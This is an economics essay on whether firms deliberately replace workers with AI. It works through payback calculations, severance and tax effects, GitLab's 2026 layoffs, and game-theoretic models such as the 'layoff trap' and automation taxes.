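The same disagreement came up in a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die software company, wrote that small workshops had taken up numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that it worked well only with an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines. But he too thought that Noble had overstated how far automation oppresses workers and strips them of their skills.

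These accounts conflict less when we consider who was choosing and when. Noble's best evidence concerns developers and the Air Force around 1950. By the time most of Lewis's firms bought numerical control, record-playback was no longer a serious option, so they were comparing numerical control with ordinary machines. A buyer can have purely technical reasons for choosing a product even if its designers cared a great deal about control. The same could be true of AI. If developers sell only systems that take over whole jobs, a customer who buys one has not rejected a system that would have kept the workers, because nobody offered one.

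The later fall in production jobs does not settle the argument, because both Noble and his critics could have predicted it. According to *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, an NBER working paper, industries that were more exposed to computer-controlled tools between 1970 and 2010 raised labour productivity and cut production jobs, although union members were shielded from the losses.

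### Five explanations for the same job cuts

Investigators rarely see a board's reasoning, so they have to infer it from indirect evidence. The table lists the evidence to expect under each explanation. "Reopened posts" means the firm soon advertises the jobs it cut, and "later rehiring" means staffing recovers over a year or more.

| | Deliberate replacement | By-product of productivity | Weak demand or earlier over-hiring | Pretext | Cuts to free money for AI |
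|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Planned with the AI purchase | After AI has freed up time, with no date set beforehand | Follows falling sales or a hiring boom | Follows some other problem; AI appears in the announcement | Just before or alongside large AI spending |
| **Tasks that lose staff** | Those the firm expects AI to do | Those AI has made faster | Those with less demand, or teams that grew too much | Many that AI does not do | Whatever the firm can best spare |
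| **Output** | Holds steady or grows with fewer people | Usually rises | Falls or stalls before the cuts | Depends on the real cause | Falls in the units that lost staff |
| **Reopened posts** | Few, unless AI fails | Few of the same, some with new duties | Few until demand recovers | Often the same jobs, perhaps under new titles or abroad | Few of the same; more in AI teams |
| **Internal documents** | Labour saving is a main benefit | Speed, quality or revenue is the main benefit | Sales forecasts and staffing ratios | Another reason in the budget | A transfer from payroll to AI |
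| **Later rehiring** | If AI disappoints | If demand grows enough | When sales recover | When the real problem passes | If AI spending falls or pays off |

Deliberate replacement looks much the same from outside as replacement that is a by-product of productivity gains. In both cases, AI does some of the work, the same tasks lose staff, and output holds up. Only documents and, to some extent, timing distinguish the two. An outsider who has only job advertisements and sales figures can show that AI replaced labour, but will struggle to show that anyone planned it.

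Rehiring is also a poor guide to whether a company meant to replace workers with AI. A travel company that used AI as a pretext for layoffs will rehire when bookings recover, and an insurer that expected AI to handle claims will rehire when it finds that AI can't. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the company put an AI system into use and what, at the time of the layoffs, it expected the system to do.

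More than one of these explanations can also be true of the same cut. Pretext always accompanies another explanation, since a firm that misstates its reason for a cut must have a real one. Cutting staff to free up money for AI is easy to confuse with replacement because AI is the cause in both cases. But if a company closes its events team to pay for data centres, those people lose their jobs because of AI spending, even though AI doesn't take over their work.

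### Weighing the evidence

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1 that AI really took over the work at some firm rather than being a pretext. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if AI took over the work divided by the chance of seeing it if AI was a pretext. The numbers here are invented.

The firm issues a press release crediting AI for its layoffs. Suppose 60% of firms where AI really replaced workers would issue one, as would 40% of firms that needed a pretext. The ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, so even odds that AI really replaced the workers become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The press release is weak evidence because both kinds of firm have reason to issue it.

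The investigator then obtains independent proof, such as system logs, that AI was already handling the work before the cut. Suppose such proof would turn up at 70% of the firms with real replacement and at 10% of those with a pretext, where AI might have taken over some work unrelated to the cut. The proof is then 7 times as likely at a firm with real replacement, so the odds of real replacement rise from 1.5 to 1 to 10.5 to 1, or about 91%. An investigator who was sceptical before seeing any evidence, at odds of 1 to 4, would end at about 2.6 to 1.

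If a thorough search finds no such proof, that is evidence of a pretext. The search would find nothing at 30% of the firms with real replacement and 90% of those with a pretext, so the likelihood ratio is one third. The odds of real replacement fall from 3:2 to 1:2, which makes pretext the more likely explanation.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds information that the earlier pieces did not. If ten newspapers repeat the press release and the investigator counts each report as a new ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to almost 58 to 1 even though the reports add no new information. The same caution applies when a chief executive repeats the claim to investors.

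Odds of 10.5 to 1 also don't show whether the replacement was deliberate. Logs of AI doing the work are about as likely whether job losses were the aim or a by-product, so they barely change the odds that it was deliberate. The business case for the purchase would be better evidence. If a labour saving is listed as the main benefit in 80% of deliberate cases and, because of how firms fill in forms, in 40% of the others, finding this in the business case would double the odds of deliberate replacement. Evidence that the board would have approved the purchase without any labour saving should sharply lower those odds.

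### What would count against the claim

The strongest evidence against deliberate replacement at a single firm would be a business case showing that AI would be profitable even without the labour savings, especially if the firm then found other work for its spare staff. Deliberate replacement would also be less likely if the firm cut jobs in work that AI doesn't do, or if similar firms without AI cut just as many jobs at the same time.

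The claim about firms in general would be weaker if employers that cannot easily cut staff, for example because a union agreement guarantees staffing levels, bought as much AI as similar employers that can. Labour savings would then be unlikely to be the main reason for buying it. The claim would also be weaker if firms usually moved spare workers to other jobs, or if boards mostly approved AI to raise revenue and later held managers to revenue targets.

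Someone who believes the claim could explain away any of this evidence. They could say that a fall in headcount shows replacement, that a firm whose headcount rose would otherwise have hired more, and that managers who give technical reasons are hiding the real ones. Managers sometimes have reason to keep quiet. In 1960 the trade magazine *Tooling and Production* suggested that firms were not publishing their savings from numerical control because the figures would invite renegotiation, which Noble takes to mean with unions. But if a manager's admission would support the claim, an interview without one must weaken it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose 5% of managers who planned to replace workers would admit it in an interview, and 1% of the others would say the same by mistake or as a boast. An admission then multiplies the odds by 5, and an interview without one multiplies them by 0.96.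 Sixty interviews without an admission, if they were independent, would cut the odds to about a twelfth of what they were.

### Why firms can choose alike without coordinating

Many firms could deliberately replace workers without having agreed to do so together. When proofreading software becomes cheaper than a proofreader, every publisher faces the same comparison and can reach the same decision without speaking to the others. Competition can also push them all to switch, even if each would rather have kept its proofreaders.

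Numerical control spread through such pressures. Noble quotes a trade-magazine editor warning readers that the technology would help their competitors just as much as it helped them. The Air Force expected its contractors to have modern equipment, and the contractors began to demand the same of their suppliers, so a small workshop might have to buy a numerically controlled machine to keep its customers. Two workshops could buy the same machine for that reason without knowing of each other. Today's firms often share software vendors, consultants and large investors, any of whom can give many boards the same advice.

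Showing coordination would require different evidence, such as messages between competitors about staffing plans, or a group of firms keeping AI systems that lose money for each of them and would be profitable only if they all cut jobs together.

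## When replacing a worker pays

A publisher that compares only a proofreader's pay with the price of proofreading software leaves out most of the costs of switching. Somebody has to connect the software to the publisher's systems, check its work and correct its mistakes, and the publisher may owe a dismissed proofreader severance pay. These costs determine whether the replacement makes money, and how soon.

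### A job that costs $80,000 a year

Suppose a job costs an employer $80,000 a year in wages and benefits, and an AI system can do all of it. The employer pays $10,000 a year to use the system, $12,000 for the time a colleague spends checking it, and $3,000 to put right the errors that get through. That comes to $25,000, so the employer saves $55,000 a year. But it first has to spend $60,000 on integration (connecting the system to its data, testing it and training staff) and $20,000 on severance. The time it takes to recover this outlay is the payback period:

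(integration + severance) ÷ (pay saved − yearly cost of the AI) = $80,000 ÷ $55,000 ≈ 1.5 years

If the worker resigns or retires, the employer pays no severance and recovers its $60,000 in about 1.1 years.

The result depends heavily on how much of the job AI can do. If it can do only 60%, and the employer replaces the worker with a part-timer paid $32,000 to do the rest, the yearly saving drops to $23,000 and the payback period grows to about 3.5 years. The saving falls by 58%, though AI does only 40% less of the work, because the system costs as much to run as before. If AI could do less than about 31% of the job, the employer would never recover its money.

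The running cost matters just as much. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, said in the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that using AI instead of people was still quite expensive in many professions, though he expected the cost to fall.

The employer could also keep the worker and give them other work. If AI does all of the old job and the new work is worth $66,250 a year, the employer gains $41,250 a year after paying for the AI and recovers the integration cost in 1.5 years, the same as with a layoff. In the longer run, keeping the worker is better only if the new work is worth more than the $80,000 they cost. An employer with work that valuable therefore has little reason to lay the worker off.

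### Why a firm may stop at partial automation

Employers can often pay more for a system that does more of the job. Suppose a system that does 60% of the job still costs $25,000 a year, as before, but one that does the whole job now costs $70,000.

| Share of the job AI does | Yearly cost of AI and checking | Pay saved | Net yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $25,000 | $48,000 | $23,000 |
| 80% | $35,000 | $64,000 | $29,000 |
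| 100% | $70,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 |

Raising automation from 60% to 80% costs an extra $10,000 and saves another $16,000 in pay. Going from 80% to 100% saves the same amount but costs an extra $35,000. The employer does best to automate 80% and pay people to do the rest, even though full automation is possible and still costs less each year than using no AI.

In the model by Li and colleagues, costs rise this steeply because each further gain in accuracy takes more data and computing power than the one before. The worker in the model resolves whatever uncertainty the AI leaves, so a more accurate system saves more of their time. It pays an employer to keep buying accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. Their computer-vision estimates cover 420 tasks and draw on a survey of 3,778 experts about how accurate the work needed to be. The most economical level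 of automation was high for simple tasks with few steps and lower for complicated ones.

Their conclusion that partial automation will often last is less well supported for AI that many firms share. In their model, firms that split the cost of developing a system and adopt it will usually automate the large majority of the task. Most chatbots and coding agents are shared like this. Integration costs can also be shared. If the $60,000 covered ten identical jobs that AI could do completely for $25,000 each, the payback period with layoffs would be less than six months, and most of the outlay would be severance.

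### Severance, layoffs and unfilled posts

An employer owes severance only if it dismisses someone, so high severance favours attrition and slower hiring over layoffs. With the system that does 60% of the job for $25,000, an employer would recover its money in 3.5 years through a layoff and 2.6 years through attrition. An employer that wants its money back within three years would therefore reject the layoff but accept attrition.

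Waiting for people to leave also costs money. Where AI can do the whole job for $25,000, the employer misses out on about $4,600 of savings for every month of delay, so paying $20,000 in severance costs the same as waiting a little over four months. In the retailer's support team, where 12 departures take six months, the average wait is about three months, which makes attrition slightly cheaper than layoffs. Layoffs would be cheaper if people rarely left the team.

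Severance can be far higher than $20,000. GitLab (2026), which sells software-development tools, told investors in June that cutting about 350 jobs would cost $30 million to $35 million, or $86,000 to $100,000 per job. Severance alone was lower, because that total includes payments to keep other employees from leaving, according to GitLab's earnings release. GitLab's employees may also cost much more than $80,000 a year each. But if severance in the example were $90,000, a layoff would take 2.7 years to pay back instead of 1.5, while attrition would still take 1.1 years.

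Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated how firing costs affect a whole labour market. The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, and AI "workers" apply for the same jobs at 70% of the human wage. A firm dismisses a person if a suitable AI is available and the wages saved over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing. The arrival of AI reduced the number of people in work by 12.2 on average, but by only 5.0 when Fofanah made firing too expensive to be worthwhile. Those five jobs were lost because AI filled vacancies that people would otherwise have filled. When firms could dismiss people, most of those dismissed found new jobs, but they added to the competition for vacancies.

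These numbers come from a simulated market and are not a forecast for a real one. Wages in the simulation cannot fall, and AI applicants can apply to several firms at once while people have to search. Oddly, job losses rise to 27.7 when AI costs as much as a person. Firms then have no reason to dismiss anyone, but they expand less than they would with cheap AI, and AI still fills many of the vacancies. Real employers don't choose software from a pool of job applicants, so this result may not apply to them.

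The simulation does illustrate more generally that demand matters as much as it did for the translation agency. When customers responded strongly to lower prices, AI eliminated only about two jobs, even with dismissals allowed.

### Taxes on workers and on software

When a person and a machine cost nearly the same, tax can determine which one a firm chooses. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that US law taxes labour much more heavily than the equipment and software that can replace it. In their conference draft, the effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%, depending partly on how much workers value health and pension benefits. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

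Suppose a proofreader would check a page for $2.25 after tax, and taxes raise the employer's cost to $3. If software can do it for $2.80, with almost no tax, the employer saves 20 cents by switching. But the economy now uses $2.80 worth of resources on something a person would have done for $2.25, and the government loses 75 cents in tax. This is so-so automation, and the tax system encourages it. Acemoglu and his co-authors estimated that the best possible tax rates would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points.

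In 2025, Congress again reduced the tax on equipment and software. Its reconciliation act permanently restored full "expensing", which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of such a purchase from its taxable profit immediately instead of over several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the act cut the tax rate on corporations' returns on new investment from 10.8% to 3.3% for equipment, and from 20.2% to 1.8% for off-the-shelf software. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the 2020 paper, which used a different method. Despite these cuts, the Congressional Research Service expects business investment to rise by only about 1.4%.

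The change does little for a firm that rents its AI. In *How Businesses Deduct Software Costs for Tax Purposes*, the accounting firm Sensiba treats subscriptions separately from software that a firm buys or develops. Firms normally deduct subscription fees as an ordinary expense when they pay them. Michel points out in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that they deduct wages the same way. So $10,000 spent on an AI subscription reduces taxable profit by the same amount, in the same year, as $10,000 spent on wages.

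ITEP, a tax-policy think tank, argues that tax law favours automation because a firm can deduct the full price of a $500,000 machine at once, but can deduct $500,000 of wages spread over ten years only as it pays them. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the firm keeps the money for future wages until they are due.

In the $80,000 example, only the $60,000 integration cost could benefit from expensing. If all of it counted as software development, the old rules would have spread the deduction over five years. For a firm that pays 21% tax and can earn 7% on its money, deducting it all immediately is worth about $1,500, which is too little to change many decisions. Taxes on labour make a larger difference, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI subscriptions, and income tax raises the pay that workers ask for. Expensing is worth more to AI developers, who buy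 chips and build data centres, and competition may force them to pass some of the benefit on to customers.

The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects on other grounds, saying that the 2020 paper's view of self-checkout leaves out the productive work people can do once they no longer staff the tills. How much this matters depends on whether those workers find such work, and how soon.

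### What developers need to sell

Some investors in AI, such as Sebastian Duesterhoeft, describe wages as AI's market. Geoffrey Hinton expects the industry to rely on replacing workers to recover its roughly trillion dollars of spending.

A rough calculation shows how many workers AI would have to replace to cover that spending. Suppose developers spend $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, want a return of 10% a year, and use half their revenue for running costs. They would need about $530 billion a year in revenue. If employers paid them half of the $80,000 saved on each job, as in Cory Doctorow's description, their AI would have to replace about 13 million workers. But competition between developers could push the price well below $40,000 per job. At the earlier example's price of $10,000 a year, the number would rise to 53 million.

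The company that He and colleagues studied was already paying about that much, $856 a month, for AI coding tools for each developer it still employed. If employers spent the same amount per worker on about 50 million workers, they would provide the $530 billion without replacing anyone. Investment on this scale therefore requires enormous sales, but it doesn't necessarily require employers to replace workers.

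Replacement becomes more important as spending grows. If developers spent $3 trillion, they would need to equip about 150 million workers at that price, nearly everyone with a job in the US. They would probably have to charge more instead, and an employer that eliminates an $80,000 salary can afford a higher price than one that buys a tool for a worker it keeps.

Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on AI-agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. Even if the forecast is right, these totals won't show how much of the spending replaced wages, and only part of the money will reach the owners of data centres.

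How a developer charges also affects whether it gains from its customers' layoffs. GitLab earns most of its revenue from fees for each user, or "seat". Its finance chief, Jessica Ross, said in June that customers had given up more seats than expected, mostly because of layoffs. But GitLab charges for its new AI-agent product by use, and its chief executive, Bill Staples, said customers were paying for it from AI budgets, on top of what they already spent on development tools. He did not say that the money came from wages.

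In a letter in May, GitLab's chief executive wrote that the market had gone from tens of dollars per user per month to hundreds, and was "headed to thousands". A tool that costs thousands of dollars a month is expensive enough to compare with a salary. But the price is per user, so the customer would still be employing somebody to use the tool.

### Cutting jobs to pay for AI

GitLab has also cut its own workforce, and its reasons show why a link between AI and job cuts can be hard to interpret. One way to tell whether a firm replaced workers with AI or cut jobs to pay for it is to ask what would happen if the AI broke down. Work would go undone if the AI had replaced workers, but not if the firm had only wanted the money, because it would already have dropped the work or given it to other people.

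GitLab cut 350 jobs in June 2026, about 14% of its workforce. Staples had told employees in May that the restructuring was "not an AI optimization or cost cutting exercise". GitLab planned to leave 22 countries, remove up to three layers of management, and reinvest the vast majority of the savings in its remaining staff, new products and internal AI tools. It could close small foreign operations and remove managers without AI doing anyone's work. But it also planned to have AI agents take over internal reviews, approvals and handoffs, and to adjust staffing to match. GitLab may therefore have replaced some of the 350 people with AI and cut others partly to pay for AI tools.

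Without the layoffs, GitLab could probably still have paid for the new products by accepting lower profits or buying back fewer shares. Its revenue had grown by 23% in a year, it held $1.36 billion in cash and investments, and it had bought back about 2.4 million of its own shares in the latest quarter.

Larger companies have given a similar reason. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that firms such as Microsoft and Meta said they needed to cut staff to free up cash as they spent heavily on AI infrastructure. *Everyone Cuts for AI. Everyone Denies AI Replacement* (Ellison, 2026) says Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs in a year when its capital spending could reach $190 billion, and that its head of human resources denied AI was replacing those roles. This article appears to be machine-written, so its claims deserve some caution. Even if each job cost $300,000 a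 year, cutting all 4,800 would save about $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the $190 billion. The savings could slightly offset the effect of AI spending on profits but could not pay for the data centres.

There is some evidence that firms cutting jobs are under financial pressure. According to Particle News' *Goldman Sachs Finds AI Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*, a short summary of the bank's research, capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster at companies that announced cuts than at others in their industry, and profits grew more slowly. This pattern would fit firms that cut jobs to pay for AI, but also firms that had borrowed too much for other reasons.

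### Whether the cuts pay off

The payback calculation shows what an employer can expect if the assumptions behind it are right. Two studies suggest that actual results are often disappointing, although neither tests this directly.

In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at organizations that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents or other automation technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and organizations with a high return on their technology were about as likely to report them as those with modest or negative results. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, concluded that cuts may "create budget room" but don't create a return. She said the organizations with the best returns used AI to make their people more productive.

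Poitevin's conclusion goes further than the survey supports. If 80% of the organizations cut jobs, only about 70 did not, a small group for comparison. The published result shows whether organizations cut jobs, not how many they cut or whether AI could do the work. Poitevin also described the cuts as a "one-time exercise by many in small amounts", and small cuts could hardly affect returns much. With a payback period of 1.5 to 3.5 years, an organization that replaced workers at the start of 2025 would not yet have recovered its investment when Gartner surveyed it, even if everything was going to plan. The survey is better evidence against the idea that layoffs reliably produce quick returns.

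In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) describes how he and his colleagues studied US public companies over five years, using hundreds of announcements about AI investments and layoffs and millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Announcements of AI investment and of job cuts due to AI rose together, and some companies cut jobs before they invested, to free up money. Share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced such layoffs. According to Particle News, Goldman's researchers found that share prices fell about 2% after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring.

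A share price that doesn't move after a layoff is weak evidence that the layoff failed. Investors may have expected the layoff, or they may think the savings and risks are about equal. They are also judging the company's prospects before anyone knows how well the AI will work.

Ma thinks that layoffs undermine the gains from AI by making the remaining employees afraid for their jobs. After companies announced AI layoffs, their employees' comments about AI became much more negative, and companies whose employees felt worse about AI tended to be less productive. Managers' optimism about AI was not significantly related to productivity. These are correlations, and employees may feel worse about AI because their company is already struggling. The comments also come from Glassdoor, where the people who post reviews may differ from their colleagues.

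Still, the effect on morale wouldn't have to be large to matter. Suppose the employer in the example has ten workers who each cost $80,000 a year, and lays one off. If the other nine become 2% less productive, the employer loses work worth $14,400 a year, and the payback period rises from 1.5 years to about two. If they become 7.6% less productive, the entire saving disappears.

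## How competition and bargaining power could push firms to replace too many workers

The payback calculation covers only the employer's own costs and savings, not the sales other firms lose when a dismissed worker has less money to spend. If that loss is large enough, each firm could have a sound reason to cut jobs, yet all of them could end up with lower profits.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) models this problem. In the model, N identical firms sell the same product. People do all the work at first, and each firm then decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. Every automated task puts one person out of work. A task costs w when a person does it and c when AI does it, so automating it saves the firm s = w − c.

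Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product of the sector they work in. A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the lost pay, for example from a new job or from benefits. Each automated task therefore removes this much spending from the sector:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms charge the same price and sell equal amounts, so they share the loss equally. The firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N, and its rivals bear the rest.

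Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and integration gets harder as they go on. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The firm stops when that cost equals what it still gains from one more task, s − ℓ/N. It therefore automates

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of spending and automate only (s − ℓ)/k.

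Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an AI system that costs 30% of a wage, workers who spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers who recover 30% of their pay. With w = 1 and k = 1, the saving per automated task, s, is 0.7 and the loss of demand, ℓ, is 0.35. The joint optimum is to automate 35% of tasks, and a monopolist would do the same because it bears the whole loss. With five firms, each bears a loss of only 0.07 per task it automates, so each automates 63% of its tasks. With many firms, each one's share of the loss is close to zero and they automate 70%, twice the joint optimum.

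This table uses the formulas to show how much profit one of the five firms gains or loses compared with a sector without AI, as a percentage of the firm's original wage bill.

| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | +6.1% | −1.7% |
| **This firm automates 63%** | +10.0% | +2.2% |

Each firm earns more by automating 63% of tasks, whatever the others do. When all five do so, each gains 2.2% instead of the 6.1% it could have had. With very many firms, the gain disappears. Workers' total income, including what displaced workers recover, falls by about 25% when firms automate 35% of tasks and by 44% when they automate 63%.

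Owners in this example are still slightly better off than without AI. They can end up worse off if AI saves less than the spending it removes. Suppose AI costs 70% of a wage and integration is free. For each task it automates, each of the five firms saves 0.3 and loses only 0.07 in sales, so it automates everything. Once all five have done this, each has saved 0.3 per task but lost 0.35 in sales.

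### Deliberate choices with an unwanted total

Each firm in the model deliberately replaces workers with AI to save on payroll, even though it foresees the fall in the sector's sales. The firms reach the total of 63% without any of them choosing it or needing to coordinate.

In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, the political writer Ganz (2026) recognises here Karl Marx's idea of "coercive competition", in which firms must do things that make sense for each of them but damage the economy they all depend on. Managers often describe competition similarly, as pressure to copy a rival before it can undercut them. In the basic model, however, rivals don't force a firm to automate, since it automates 63% even if they hold back. Competition matters because it leaves the firm bearing so little of the damage.

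Pressure from rivals does appear in an extension of the model, where AI produces more per task than a person. A firm can then take sales from its rivals by automating more than they do. When every firm tries this, the gains cancel out, but all of them have automated more. This is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that "better" AI makes the problem worse. AI that is only cheaper does not widen the gap between the joint optimum and what the firms choose. If its cost fell from 30% to 10% of a wage, the joint optimum would rise to 55% and the five firms' choice to 83%, so the gap would stay at 28 percentage points.

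*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which a firm's decision to keep workers depends heavily on what other firms do. Local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, already use AI and must decide whether to keep a team of specialists working with it. The team's pay is a fixed cost, while AI fees rise and fall with sales. Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. If it hands much of the work to AI, it keeps only 70 cents but saves $200,000 in pay. The full team is therefore worth keeping only if sales exceed $1 million.

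Now suppose sales are $1.05 million per firm when all firms keep their teams. Keeping the team then earns a firm $10,000 more than automating. If they all automate, their former staff spend less locally, sales fall to $950,000 per firm, and automating earns $10,000 more. Either situation can last, although every firm makes $80,000 more when they all keep their teams. A firm may therefore cut its team because it expects other firms to cut theirs. Part of the effect depends on the region being small, because fees paid to an AI supplier elsewhere are lost to local businesses, but the supplier's staff and owners spend some of that money where they live.

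### Changing the assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax some of their assumptions. The table applies their formulas to the five-firm example, changing one thing at a time.

| | Joint optimum | Five firms choose | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35% | 63% | 28 |
| Wages fall by 20% | 22% | 44% | 22 |
| Owners spend half their profits in the sector | 35% | 58% | 23 |
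| Displaced workers recover 60% of their pay | 50% | 66% | 16 |
| Workers spend 1% of their income in the sector | 69% | 70% | Less than 1 |

The basic model holds wages fixed. If layoffs push wages down, workers become cheaper relative to AI and firms automate less, but each firm still ignores most of the spending its layoffs remove. For all five firms to stop automating, wages would have to fall by about two-thirds, almost to the cost of the AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that stopping automation this way would do little for workers.

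The model unrealistically assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector, but relaxing this assumption changes the result less than one might expect. The last tasks a firm automates cost nearly as much to integrate as they save, so they add little profit for owners to spend, while each displaced worker loses a whole wage. The more severe assumption is that the money firms pay for AI and integration leaves the sector, even though engineers and AI suppliers buy things too. Some workers may also gain. In the model of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation lowers the income of low-skilled workers but sharply raises that of high-skilled workers, whose extra spending would offset part of the loss.

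The argument depends on the assumption that re-employment is slow. If displaced workers recovered all of their former pay, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think incomplete recovery is more likely, because earlier generations of displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But their model has only one period, so it cannot show how long the trap would last.

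The paper assumes throughout that firms are identical. It describes this and its other simplifications as conservative, meaning that the real problem is probably worse, but uneven firm sizes could easily make it smaller. By the same reasoning, a firm that had 60% of the market and bore 60% of the lost sales would stop automating at 49%. Four small rivals with 10% each would automate about 67%, and the average across the sector would be 56%, compared with 63% with identical firms.

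A "sector" is also hard to define. Workers at five translation agencies spend almost nothing on translation, so the gap nearly disappears there. Half of workers' income is a plausible figure only for something like the whole consumer economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one sector understates the problem, because layoffs there reduce sales everywhere else. That is reasonable, but other things also adjust in a whole economy. For example, a central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls, and the model has no central bank.

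The basic model also leaves out the productivity effect, in which lower costs lead a firm to expand and hire people for the tasks it hasn't automated, because it assumes that a task yields one unit of output whether a person or AI does it. In Fofanah's simulated labour market, AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers hardly responded to lower prices, and almost nothing when they responded strongly.

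Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measured none of this in real firms. Their theory explains what firms have an incentive to do, and they describe it as identifying a vulnerability, not an active crisis. They suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They add that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show.

### The case for an automation tax

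If firms automate too much because rivals bear most of the cost, a government could tax each firm for the cost it imposes on others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and the standard example is a tax on pollution. In the five-firm example, four-fifths of the lost spending falls on rivals, so the tax on each automated task would be 28% of a wage. Each firm would then stop automating at 35%.

Other policies fail in the model because they don't change what a firm gains from automating one more task. A basic income adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate, so they still choose 63%. It could even widen the gap if higher sales attracted new firms, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the loss. A profit tax takes a fixed fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still consider basic income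 useful for supporting living standards, and they limit their conclusion to the simple version in the model.

Retraining helps because it raises the share of their former pay that displaced workers recover. Increasing that share from 30% to 60% cuts the gap from 28 points to 16, but retraining would close the gap only if it restored their entire former income. Revenue from the tax could pay for retraining, and the tax could then fall as more people found good jobs.

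A voluntary agreement would be unstable. If four of the five firms agreed to maximise their combined profit, they would automate 42% while the fifth stayed at 63%. Each of the four would then earn more by leaving the agreement.

In the March version of the paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that "only" an automation tax can correct the problem. In the abstract that Ganz quoted in August, they write that such a tax can correct it, without ruling out other remedies. The weaker wording is easier to defend, since they compared six policies on a single problem and left out the costs of running them. They also warn that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad.

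It is also hard to decide what to tax. In the model, one automated task always means one lost job. The retailer's chatbot and its drafting assistant each reduced the support team from 100 people to 88, but only the chatbot automated tasks. A tax on automated tasks would miss the assistant, even though 12 people's spending is lost either way. A tax on layoffs would miss the jobs that firms never fill. The US currently taxes labour more heavily than software, and narrowing that gap would be a simpler place to begin because nobody would have to count automated tasks.

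Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary scheme instead, in which firms that had automated would pay those that kept their teams. California similarly makes carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would end once firms had rebuilt their teams, because keeping a team would then be the profitable choice. In the layoff trap, by contrast, firms would go back to automating 63% as soon as the tax ended, unless displaced workers had become better at recovering their income.

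### Pay above the market rate

Firms may also replace too many workers because some jobs pay more than the same people could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent. It can come from a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard and stay. Higher pay for a rare skill or an unpleasant job is not a rent in this sense.

Suppose a print worker earns $40 an hour but could earn, and produce, only $30 an hour in another job. A machine can do the print work for $35 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by using the machine, but the worker loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. The economy spends $35 an hour on the machine to free a worker who produces only $30 an hour elsewhere. If the print job had paid $30, the firm would have kept the worker.

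Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that automation tends to hit jobs with high rents. They tested this on US data from 1980 to 2016. They expected workers in the middle and upper-middle of the pay range in each exposed group to lose the most, because those at the bottom had no rents to lose and some of the best-paid jobs could not be automated. They found the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group. They also estimated rents directly, for example from how rarely people quit a job and how much pay they lost after a layoff, and found that exposed groups had moved towards jobs with lower rents.

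On average, automation displaced people from jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% over the period, but pushing workers out of these jobs offset 60–90% of the gain. These estimates depend on their model and use data from before generative AI. They also assume that the pay premium stays roughly fixed, which matters because the machine would no longer be worth buying if the print worker could keep the job by accepting $34 an hour.

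Unlike the layoff trap, this problem can arise without competition. A monopolist would bear all the lost spending but would still buy the $35 machine. The firm also doesn't have to be hostile to its workers or their union, because it compares $40 with $35 as it would for any other cost.

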